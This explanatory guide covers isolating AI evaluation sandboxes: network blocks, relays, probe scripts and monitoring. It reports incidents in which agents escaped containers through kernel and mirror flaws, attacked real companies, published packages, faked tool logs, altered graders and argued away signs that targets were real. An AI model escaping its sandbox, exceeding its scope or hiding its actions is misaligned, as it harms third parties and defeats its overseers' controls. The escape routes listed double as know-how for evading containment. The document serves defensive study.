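| 6. Probe every route from inside | A probe gets through, or fails even with the network on |
| 7. Solve the task in the sealed sandbox | The solution needs something out of scope |
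| 8. Write the scope into the prompt | The prompt describes the network but gives no rule |

### Closing the routes

The network block belongs outside the sandbox, on the host machine or in the cloud network, because an agent that gains administrator rights inside the sandbox can rewrite any rule there. It should refuse all IPv4 and IPv6 traffic by default, except what is explicitly listed. A second block at another level protects against mistakes in the first. Anthropic, for example, has set its computing clusters to refuse outgoing traffic by default.

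In the simplest layout, the harness runs outside the sandbox and passes only commands into it, so the sandbox needs no network connection. Products such as Claude Code include their own harness, which often runs in the same sandbox as the commands. A harness inside the sandbox needs a relay, a small program outside the sandbox that forwards its requests to the model's provider and adds the API key. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes such a relay for SplitBench, the paper's framework for grading coding agents.

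A relay also has to limit what it forwards. Many providers offer web search, code execution and file storage through the same API as the model. Searches run on the provider's machines, and their traffic never passes through the evaluator's firewall, so an evaluator who opens the firewall only for the model's API without filtering requests may still give the agent access to the web. An agent could also use shared storage to leave files for later runs. SplitBench's relay therefore forwards only requests for model output by default.

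The sandbox itself can also have flaws. Containers share their host's kernel, the core of its operating system. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Houlamy and colleagues, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take over its host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it is the better choice for security tests, though it needs prompt security updates too.

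### Secrets and packages

A practice system needs passwords and keys for the agent to find. A made-up password can still open a real system if it is weak. For example, some real databases accept the user name `postgres` with the password `postgres`, and agents got into real systems in 2026 by guessing passwords. The evaluator should therefore generate a long random secret for each run. If that secret later turns up in outside traffic, the evaluator can tell which run it came from. A task about guessing weak passwords can't use random secrets, so it relies entirely on the network block to keep the agent out of real systems.

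Real keys may be left over from building the sandbox. Before closing the network, the evaluator should run TruffleHog or a similar scanner on the finished image and search it for the exact values used during the build.

For packages, many teams use a mirror, a local server with copies of public software. Many mirrors fetch a missing package from the internet on request, which makes them a route out. In OpenAI's internal tests, agents exploited vulnerabilities in a mirror called Artifactory to get around the network controls. They had earlier used its shared credentials to build a message board for passing notes between runs. A plain folder of files gives an agent much less to attack. For a Python project, two commands are enough:

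```
pip download -r requirements.txt -d wheels
pip install --no-index --find-links wheels -r requirements.txt
```

The evaluator runs the first command before sealing the sandbox and the second inside it. The `--no-index` option stops the installer from contacting the public registry.

### Names that nobody else can own

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, has reserved certain names and addresses for tests and examples:

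| Purpose | Reserved |
|---|---|
| Names of test systems | Anything ending in `.test` |
| Names in documents | Anything ending in `.example`; also `example.com`, `example.net` and `example.org` |
| IPv4 addresses | `192.0.2.0/24`, `198.51.100.0/24` and `203.0.113.0/24` |
| IPv6 addresses | `2001:db8::/32` |

Nobody can register a domain ending in `.test`, so an invented company at `northgate.test` can't share its domain with a real one. `example.com` leads to a real information page, so it works better as an example in documents than as a target in an evaluation.

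Each of the three IPv4 documentation ranges has 256 addresses, enough for most practice networks. Evaluators often use private addresses such as `10.0.0.5` instead, but their office or cloud network may use the same ones. If the network block fails, a request to a private address could reach a colleague's server, while a request to a documentation address should not reach any real machine.

A `.test` ending also reveals to the agent that it is in a test, which may defeat the purpose of some evaluations. An evaluator who needs a convincing name can register a real domain and keep paying for it, so that nobody else can own it. The evaluator needs to check any other name before each run, because somebody could have registered it since the last one. The check should cover the registration record as well as the website, since a domain can have an owner but no site. Even repeated checks won't stop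 an agent from moving on to a different site with a somewhat similar name. In one run that Irregular describes, a model did this and found credentials that someone had posted publicly on the site.

An unused package name is dangerous because the agent can publish a package under it, as Mythos 5 did. Test documents should mention only packages that the evaluator or a known project already controls.

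### Probing from inside

The evaluator should test the network block from inside the sandbox and from the agent's own user account, since network rules can differ between users. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild software they can see only through its running interface, performs this check before each run. If the check fails, the run is invalid and does not affect the model's score.

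This script tries five routes and prints the ones that are open:

```
open=0
try() { if "$@" >/dev/null 2>&1; then echo "OPEN: $*"; open=1; fi; }

try getent hosts "$PROBE_NAME"
try curl --noproxy '*' -k -m 5 "https://$PROBE_ADDRESS/"
try curl -k -m 5 "https://$PROBE_NAME/"
try pip download --no-deps --no-cache-dir -d /tmp/probe "$PROBE_PACKAGE"
try curl --noproxy '*' -m 5 http://169.254.169.254/
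exit $open
```

The name and address belong to a small web server that the evaluator runs on the internet for this purpose. The package is a public one that the task doesn't need. Each line covers a route that can stay open when the others are closed:

| Route | How it can stay open |
|---|---|
| Name lookup | The sandbox's name server passes questions on to the internet, and an agent can hide data in the names it looks up |
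| Direct address | The rules block names but not numeric addresses, or cover IPv4 only |
| Proxy | A proxy intended for one site accepts others |
| Package mirror | The mirror fetches missing packages on request |
| Cloud metadata service | It has an internal address, which rules for internet traffic may not cover, and it can supply credentials for the evaluator's cloud account |

DNS lookups are easy to overlook. Containers on Docker's "internal" networks couldn't open outside connections, but their DNS lookups could still leave through the host until Docker fixed this in 2024.

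A probe also fails if `curl` isn't installed or somebody has mistyped the address, and the result looks the same as a sealed network. The evaluator therefore has to run the script once with the network on, in the same image and on the same type of cloud machine, where it should report every route as open. After the sealed run, the evaluator's web server log should be empty. Checking it catches traffic that gets out even though the reply never comes back. The probes should also cover IPv6, the host machine and the evaluator's other internal systems.

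The script takes about a minute, so the evaluator can run it before every evaluation and after any change to the image, the firewall, the harness or the cloud account. But it tests only the routes somebody thought of, and the escape attempt in Anthropic's requirements can find others. If the model finds one, the evaluator can close it and add it to the script. Even if the model finds none, a more capable one might. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, treats the evaluation environment as part of the security boundary and argues for assessing its security together with the model's abilities.

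### Checking that the task has a solution

The evaluator should first solve the task inside the sealed sandbox, with only the agent's permissions, to make sure that the agent has no need to look elsewhere. A prepared solution shows that the target responds and the flag is there, but it doesn't reveal a faulty prompt like the one in some of AISI's runs, so someone who hasn't seen the solution should also try the task from the prompt alone.

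Established benchmarks need this check too. Houlamy and colleagues reviewed all 202 tasks in two public coding benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, and excluded two tasks because the reference solution failed the benchmark's own tests. A target can also stop working partway through a run, especially a run of 10 hours or more. A small program outside the sandbox can check every minute that the target still responds, and stop the run if it doesn't.

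Some researchers deliberately set impossible tasks to find out whether an agent cheats. They can't make sure that every task is solvable, so the other barriers matter more.

### Why clean trial runs prove little

It might seem easier to run the evaluation many times and see whether any agent gets out. If the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the upper limit that Irregular gives, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one incident in *n* runs is 1 − 0.9999^*n*. For a 95% chance:

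n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

| Trial runs | Chance of at least one incident |
|---|---|
| 122 (the size of AISI's test) | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

At Anthropic's rate of about 4 in 100,000, the evaluator would need about 70,000 runs.

Few evaluators could complete 30,000 runs. At ten hours each, the runs would take 300,000 hours of agent time. Irregular usually has 48–72 hours to complete an evaluation, so it would have to run more than 4,000 agents at once, then do the same for the next model. Shorter trial runs would be a poor substitute because the incidents usually came late, often hundreds of turns into a simulation.

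An incident can also go unnoticed. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic found none of its break-ins until it searched for them in July, and that this search missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic didn't find until August, while it was compiling material for the evaluator METR.

The proof that the environment is sealed therefore has to come from the network checks. An agent may use an open route only once in 10,000 runs, but the network check script tries it every time, so one run of the script is enough to find it. Trial runs with agents are still useful for discovering routes that aren't in the script.

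### Guidance from governments and other companies

On 12 November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*, which focuses on tests of cyber capability. The Directorate warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also recommends using short-lived credentials, working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. To rehearse, the operator can run the probe script with the network on, cut the connection, and run the script again to check that every route is closed.

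In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it wants to help develop shared practices that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements on developers. In August, OpenAI announced a review of its outside testing, including how it handles credentials and requests for internet access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but this applies to training, not to tests by outside partners.

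In August, Irregular promised a white paper on best practice, and OpenAI said it would take part, but Irregular doesn't appear to have published it by early December. METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents, and its findings may lead to further advice. For now, Anthropic's requirements are the most specific of those covered here, but they apply only to organisations that test its models.

### Whether a realistic test needs the internet

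Sealing an environment makes a test less realistic, because real attackers use the internet to research their targets and download tools. If an agent can't do the same, the test may understate how much a model could help an attacker, and the developer may release the model with too few safeguards. AISI gave its agents open access for this reason. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* presents Irregular's view as a general claim that full testing requires internet access, but Irregular's own wording is that controlled access is "at times critical" for realistic evaluations.

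Anthropic makes isolation the default. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, the company works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. In October, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions, and that Anthropic had cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

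AISI has since moved towards this position. It admits in its incident report that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time. By 1 October, it had tightened its controls and could resume most of its evaluations, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Irregular has reportedly cut off internet access altogether since the incidents, so the remaining disagreement is mainly about exceptions.

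The case for an exception depends on what the agent needs from the internet. AISI's agents were supposed to download tools, which an evaluator can copy into the sandbox beforehand. Researching a target from public sources is harder to reproduce in a sandbox, though saved pages can cover much of it. Neither Irregular nor AISI backs its argument with scores from the same tasks run with and without internet access. Such a comparison would show how much a sealed test understates a model's abilities, and for which tasks.

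### Designs between sealed and open

An evaluator can save copies of websites and serve them from inside the sandbox. The agent can then read and attack the copies without affecting the sites' owners. However, the copies become outdated, links to unsaved pages fail, and forms do nothing unless someone simulates the service behind them. The copies also protect nobody if the agent can still reach the real site, as Trajectory Labs found when its agents went back to Epoch AI's live website.

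An allowlist lets the agent reach selected live sites and blocks the rest. SplitBench enforces this with a proxy that checks each requested hostname against the task's list. The proxy also refuses a connection if a permitted hostname resolves to an internal address, or if an encrypted connection names a different host from the one the agent requested. Even if an agent takes over the proxy and the relay, separate firewall rules stop them from reaching the host machine or private networks.

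The proxy controls which sites the agent contacts, but not what the agent does there. If the list includes GitHub so that the agent can download a tool, the agent may also be able to open accounts, post messages and propose code, as agents did in AISI's test. A stricter proxy would check each request, so it could allow the download of one file and refuse everything else. It would have to decrypt the traffic to do this, and Houlamy and colleagues leave such a proxy for future work. If the agent needs only a few files, it is simpler for a person to download them and put them in the sandbox.

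*RecreationWorld* uses a narrower design for web tasks. The agent's environment has no general network route, only one relay to the website the agent has to rebuild and another to the model. This works well when a task needs exactly one outside system and the evaluator controls that system.

### An ordinary coding benchmark

Suppose the invented shop wants to turn its failing test into a benchmark task. The agent has no reason to attack anyone, but its environment can contain the same hazards as a security test, including the reset script and the live database password. The procedure would look like this:

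1. Copy the project without its `.env` file and without any later commits that contain the repair.
2. Start a new PostgreSQL server on a network without outside access, with a random password and the name `db.shop.test`. Set `DATABASE_URL` to match.
3. Download the project's packages beforehand and install them in the sandbox with `npm ci --offline`.
4. Run the probes from the agent's account, adding one for the shop's live database.
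5. Run the project's tests with and without the known repair. They should pass with it and fail without it.
6. Tell the agent to work only in the project folder and the test database, and not to access the internet.

The fifth step may also reveal tests that contact real services, because they fail once the network is off. The evaluator has to replace those services with local imitations, or the agent won't be able to finish the task.

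Sealing also makes the scores more accurate. Houlamy and colleagues cite evaluations in which agents searched the internet for answers or installed a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. Most coding tasks seem to need little from the open web. Across two rounds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 241 of 360 attempts in the original benchmarks and 243 under SplitBench, which allows only the sites on each task's list and turns off the provider's web search. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 284 of 358 attempts in the original benchmarks and 274 under SplitBench. The totals exclude tasks that SplitBench can't grade, such as those that end with a running service.

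An evaluator who tests on several platforms has to check the isolation of each one separately. *RecreationWorld* filters traffic by the agent's user account on Ubuntu and refuses all traffic by default on macOS and Windows. On Android, it relies on offline packages and the removal of credentials, without a verified network filter. Its Android runs may well be isolated, but there is less evidence that they are.

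Isolation also doesn't guarantee a valid score. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) argues more generally that isolation mechanisms can support a claim about isolation, but other claims need separate evidence. An agent in a perfectly sealed container can still alter the tests that grade it. When Houlamy and colleagues tried 429 such attacks on the two coding benchmarks, the original graders accepted 230.

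## Whether an agent can be relied on to notice that a system is real

If every barrier around a test fails, the agent may still notice that a system is real and stop. In the incidents at Irregular, only one of the four Claude models did so, and only after it had broken in. Anthropic first believed its models had attacked real organisations more or less unknowingly, but has since changed its view.

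### From false belief to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had mistaken the real systems they found for simulated ones because the prompt described their environment as a simulation without internet access. Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a failure to train a model to act as its developers intend. It also saw a tentative sign of progress, since the model that stopped was the newest of the three it had studied by then.

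That reading relied mostly on what the models wrote as they worked. By 31 August, Anthropic suspected that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep their original belief. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, confirmed this and conceded that the company should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their own statements. It faulted the models for biased reasoning, in which they read the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and for recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both.

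"Unknowingly" can mean that an agent didn't know a system was real, or that it didn't know it lacked permission to attack the system. The models differed on both points.

### The methods

Anthropic used five methods to study the first three incidents:

| Method | What the researchers did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Read the text the model produced before each action | The text may leave out what led to the action |
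| Isolated evidence | Showed fresh copies of the model one command result at a time | The copies lack the rest of the session, including the false prompt |
| Follow-up questions | Paused a copy of the session and asked the model about its situation | Small changes in wording change the answers |
| Resampling | Edited the session record, reran the model from that point and counted how often it took the same action | Earlier harmful actions stay in the record and may encourage more |
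| Internal activations | Used tools that turn the model's internal numerical state into words | The tools can produce descriptions that are wrong |

Language models did much of the grading, so Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. It trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. Resampling is probably more useful to someone who runs agents, because it measures what the model does under different conditions and doesn't depend on the model's explanations.

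### Opus 4.7 recognised a real company

In its reasoning, Opus 4.7 described a real website with real users. When asked follow-up questions during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. It inferred that it had permission because it could reach the site and the name matched its target's.

The researchers also asked the model how likely three explanations were. On average, it put 47% on an arrangement between a real company and the organisers, 27% on a system built for the exercise and 25% on an unrelated company. A careful tester who saw a one-in-four chance of attacking an unrelated company would have checked before downloading its users' records. But when the researchers reran key moments, the model questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When they asked who had granted the permission,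 it always conceded that its actions were not permitted. The question was leading, so this answer is weak evidence of what the model had assumed earlier.

The reruns with edited evidence are more informative:

| Added to the record | Reruns that accessed the real site | Reruns that changed data, tried to bypass a login or scanned the site |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% | 17% |
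| A banner on the site saying that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made little difference, as one would expect if the model already believed it was. Signs that the model had no permission greatly reduced the attacks. The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns per condition. If that was the number, the observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

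### Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

Early in its session, Mythos 5 wrote that the package registry's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step, it noted that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. It decided this partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, although they were genuine, and partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

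The agent never systematically tested this conclusion. In its reasoning, it clearly treated only three command results (1%) as signs of the real internet. It called 72% part of the simulation and didn't say whether the other 27% were real or simulated. Fresh copies of the same model, shown the results one at a time, judged that 79% came from real systems.

The copies hadn't received the false prompt, so bias alone doesn't explain the gap. The follow-up questions avoid this problem because they compare different points in the same session. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, the share was close to zero, although the model had found more signs of the real internet by then. Later, the harness replaced older parts of the record with a summary to save space,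 and the share rose to about 40%. The model's stated view therefore depended heavily on what was in its record.

The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers called the question a private note that operators wouldn't read (27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise). When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the probability that the target was real from 5% to 1–2% after the researchers pointed out the contradiction.

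The researchers then added certificate details and other signs of a real system to the record just before the model committed to the upload. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan in about 45% of reruns with or without the added evidence. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when the record included a line explicitly describing the host as live on the public internet and not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated registry in 22% of reruns.

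A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope also worked, but its effect soon faded:

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. Its researchers found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. But "unknowingly" describes its behavior poorly, because it had identified the danger itself and continued when the evidence for it became stronger.

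### The research model usually carried on

The internal research model tried harder to find out where it was. After its practice target shut down, it used about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It found some mixed evidence, including genuine certificates but also some implausibly fast replies. It concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet, and it reached the same conclusion in 75% of the reruns.

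This model was also biased in how it read the evidence, though less so. In the session, it judged that 31% of the evidence from this period pointed to the real internet, while a separate copy that saw each piece alone judged that 66% did. Unlike Mythos 5, it acknowledged this bias. All its answers conceded at least some bias, and 28% changed the conclusion to "real".

The model eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. In July, this looked like the behaviour Anthropic wanted, but when the researchers reran the session from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It never stopped when they replaced the name with an invented one, so the name mattered. It always stopped when they added to its reasoning a statement that the system was real.

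If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance that it had stopped. If its decisions depend on one another, a model that continues once may continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The model was much more willing to abandon the task when it had a way to do so. The researchers changed its instructions to let it end a broken task with a command, without penalty, if it gave a valid reason. It then gave up in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was down. At the later point, after it had debated whether the internet was real, only 40% of reruns ended within ten turns.

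The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to end its task eight times, but a fault in the harness made the command fail. The model never called its surroundings simulated, but it treated the targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages and considered that they might belong to someone unrelated in only 1%.

### Signals inside the models

Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. It used a tool that measures how closely the model's internal state resembles the state that usually comes before a particular word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

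A second tool, which produces a written description of the model's internal state, indicated a real environment in 44 of the 234 actions for which the model's text mentioned a simulation. It also gave stable signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers in which the model called its actions harmless. For the research model, it gave such signs in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway.

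Anthropic considers these results only weak evidence. The second tool can invent content, and "building a justification for continuing" also accurately describes an answer that argues for continuing. Without a measure of how often the tool wrongly reports "real", the 44 actions don't show that the model held a hidden belief. The main evidence against Mythos 5 is the reruns, which don't require reading its internal state.

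### How the models compare

The same word, "real", had very different effects on the three models:

| | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it called the system | Real, but part of the exercise | Simulated | Simulated, then real |
| Evidence that failed to stop it reliably | A company's registration record | Genuine-looking certificates | A real company's name |
| What stopped its original attack in every rerun | A note prohibiting access | An explicit statement that the host was live | A statement in its own reasoning that the system was real |

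Anthropic also replayed the sessions with two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 held back in every rerun and Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, compared with 23% for Mythos 5. In the research model's session, just before the break-in, Mythos 5.1 held back in about 75% of reruns but Opus 5 in almost none. So a newer model is not more cautious in every situation. The replays cover a single turn and give the newer models a record of another model's actions, so they don't show whether the newer models would have got into these situations themselves.

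### The case for the defence

Good security exercises are designed to resemble reality. Anthropic pointed out in July that a realistic target is not clear evidence that a system is real. An agent that stopped at every convincing company website would fail many legitimate tests. The prompt also contained false information about whether these models could reach real systems.

A prompt that falsely describes a simulation can justify considerable doubt that a system is real. If an agent starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then finds something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, it should still be about 91% sure. A second, equally strong and independent finding should lower this to about 50%, and a third to about 9%. If a well-made simulation could reproduce almost everything, each finding might be only 1.2 times as likely on the real internet, and the agent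 would need about 25 of them to reach even odds. The 79% result from the isolated copies therefore can't prove that Mythos 5 was unreasonable.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone doesn't establish misalignment, and that closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly found benign explanations. Training may be one such explanation when an agent mistakes a real system for a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one has usually been right.

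This defence applies better to the start of the attacks than to their continuation. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, an unlikely step in a capture-the-flag task, and made no serious attempt to test its assumption. The defence also does little for Opus 4.7, which had accepted that the company was real but wrongly treated access as permission. The false prompt makes both models' behaviour easier to understand, but the reruns support Anthropic's charge of recklessness, since each model carried on when it had good reason to check.

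### Rebuilding the incidents in a simulation

To test more models, Anthropic built an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, on a simulated internet. A second model, the auditor, ran the environment and tried to provoke misconduct. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, planting a malicious package, faking an identity or deceiving a person. They also tested attempts to get out of a sandbox during ordinary software, data and operations work:

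| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempted sandbox escape in coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

With 150 runs, the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the security exercise is far too small to rank them, but both did much better than Mythos 5. The models rank differently in the two columns. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to attempt a sandbox escape, but Sonnet 4.6 is higher in Anthropic's own chart.

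The absolute rates are probably too high, because the auditor was looking for bad behavior and the task was impossible. A deeper problem is that the environment is simulated, so a model that decides it is simulated is right. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had said that the environment was a simulation. Mythos 5 had also said this in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted the infrastructure as real but thought the people were bots or actors.

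Two very different models could produce this result. One might notice flaws in the simulation, such as messages from supposed people that read like a language model's text. It would behave well on a real system, where those flaws are absent. The other might call any system simulated, including a real one, whenever that helps it finish the task. Both could have a rate of 33% in the replication, but on real systems the first model's rate might be close to zero and the second's close to 33%. Making the simulation more realistic reduces the problem, but doesn't show what the model does when the system is real. It would also be a mistake to read too much into a low rate, because Opus 4.7, whose rate was 22%, attacked the same real company in four separate runs.

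In a simpler copy of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight models attacked the simulated site. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that rewarded cheating attacked it in 38% of runs.

### A possible cause in training

Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it now regrets its choice of which version to release. It had trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was blocked, and another without them. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable, even though it scored slightly worse on alignment tests.

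A later experiment supports the view that such exercises help. The researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and continued training it with a broader set of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Each average comes from 60 runs of 12 simulated scenarios, so the result has the same limitation as the replications.

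During training, Mythos 5 also excused risky actions in ordinary computer tasks by saying that they took place in a simulation. In one task, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it was in "a sandbox anyway". It was in fact in a sandbox, but a model that learns this excuse may also use it on a real system.

### METR's independent review

All these findings come from Anthropic, which built the models. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript but not those of the other incidents, so outsiders can check only part of the analysis. Its agreement with METR for an independent investigation includes access to transcripts and employees, and has an initial term of eight weeks, which the two can extend. If work began when Anthropic announced the agreement, the initial term ended in early November.

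METR doesn't appear to have published the result yet. Its list of updates contained no report on the incidents as of 23 November, but the list also omits METR's August investigation of OpenAI, so the absence isn't conclusive. Two other METR publications are easy to confuse with the investigation. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on that August report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for that assessment, so a report on the incidents might also contain some conclusions that readers can't check.

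Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR now has employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation of agent misbehaviour should establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards.

### What this means for ordinary coding work

Anthropic considers the behaviour in these incidents unlikely in normal use, because in ordinary coding work nobody tells the agent that the system is simulated or asks it to attack anything. Without a false prompt, an agent has one less reason to dismiss signs that a system is real. But the sandbox tests included ordinary coding tasks, and six of the eight models tried to get out in more than a quarter of runs. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which AI companies' internal agents deliberately acted against their users'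 intentions.

Opus 4.7's mistake is the easiest to imagine in a developer's project. An agent working on the invented shop might know that the customers are real, find the live database password, see that it works and conclude that it may use it. In UnderSpecBench, agents acted almost as often when the prompt described a production system as when it described a contained one. Labelling a system "production" is therefore less useful than labelling it with what the agent may do there, such as "production: no changes without the owner's approval".

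The timing of that message also matters. A rule given at the start of a session may be hundreds of turns old when the agent reaches the database, and Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder after only three turns. It is safer for the reset script to show the restriction immediately before it acts. Anthropic measured this effect in security exercises, so its size in coding work is unknown.

Developers can also recreate the false prompt by accident. Someone who writes "this is only staging" without checking gives the agent a reason to explain away signs of live data. Checking the target before the session can catch the mistake. The instructions should also say that stopping is an acceptable result, and the stop command has to work, unlike the one Opus 4.6 tried eight times.

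## Monitoring runs and repairing damage outside the test

An agent that reaches a real system may keep working, so the evaluator needs another way to detect the intrusion. In several of the 2026 cases, the evaluator or the AI developer had records of the intrusion, but nobody examined them for weeks or months.

### What to record

To find out where a command took effect, an evaluator needs records of the commands, the network connections and the use of each credential. If an agent ran the invented shop's reset script with the production address, the combined log might look like this:

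```
14:02:11 run=0417 command  npm run db:reset
14:02:12 run=0417 connect  db.shop.example:5432 result=open
14:02:12 run=0417 login    credential=shop-live account=shop
```

The agent's own record would contain only the command and the script's output, which look the same for either database. The other two lines show that the command reached the live database. The log identifies the password by name, so it doesn't expose the password itself.

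The harness can record the agent's commands, the firewall or host machine can record the connections, and the service or a credential broker can record the logins. A firewall usually can't read encrypted traffic, so its log shows which server the agent contacted but not what it sent. A broker that makes the requests for the agent can record both.

After the incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised organisations to check whether their logs would let them reconstruct an agent's instructions, tools, credentials, outside contacts and approvals, and whatever it left behind. A team can try this on an ordinary run from the previous month. The log is incomplete if nobody can tell which account the agent used.

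The logs have to be stored where the agent can't change them. US congressman Greg Casar writes in a letter to OpenAI that investigators of the Hugging Face attack found agents faking records of tool calls and trying to alter transcripts. The harness and firewall can send each log entry straight to a separate machine, using an account that can add entries but not edit or delete them.

Records of each key's use also help when outsiders steal keys. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from the evaluator METR and used a substantial amount of credit, according to METR (2026). If every run has its own key, an evaluator can more easily tell whether unexpected use came from an agent or somebody else.

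### Signals that need no judgement of intent

Some events are wrong whatever the agent was trying to do or believed about its surroundings. A simple program can detect them by comparing the log with a list:

| Signal | Why it is wrong | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| A sealed environment connects to a public address | It should have no such connection | The evaluator's own test of the network |
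| Somebody uses a decoy credential | No task requires it | A secret scanner checking which keys work |
| A production account appears in a test log | Tests have their own accounts | A colleague using the wrong settings |

The first signal would have caught all seven of Anthropic's runs at Irregular as soon as they went online. A blocked attempt to connect is weaker evidence, since ordinary software often checks for updates on its own. The evaluator should log blocked attempts but can reserve the automatic stop for connections that succeed.

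A decoy credential is a password or key that looks real but gives access to nothing useful and raises an alarm when somebody tries it. The shop could create a database account named `shop_backup` without permission to read or change any table, put its password in an old settings file, and have the server report every attempt to log in to it. This would detect attempts to use a secret, while the fake key described earlier for measuring leaks shows where a secret has been copied.

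In a capture-the-flag task, the agent may be supposed to find and use passwords. Any decoy password then has to belong to a system that the prompt puts out of scope, or the alarm will go off during permitted work. If the alarm doesn't go off, that is weak evidence of good behaviour, because the agent may never have come across the decoy.

When a test needs the internet, a connection to a public address is no longer a clear sign of a problem. The evaluator can instead list the sites that the task requires and investigate any other connection, such as the Tor traffic that alerted AISI. But AISI acknowledges that the alert came from general security monitoring, and that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The activity in the most serious run lasted about 34.5 hours, according to a timeline that Willison reproduces. The agent continued even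 after a member of the public warned that its code contained malware.

### Why content monitors struggle in security tests

A content monitor, usually a language model, checks whether what an agent writes and does is harmful. In a security test, the agent is supposed to scan networks, guess passwords and break into machines. A password attack on the practice server can differ from one on a real company only in the address. Irregular says that most existing monitors flag the permitted actions too, and that a useful monitor has to account for how each evaluation works.

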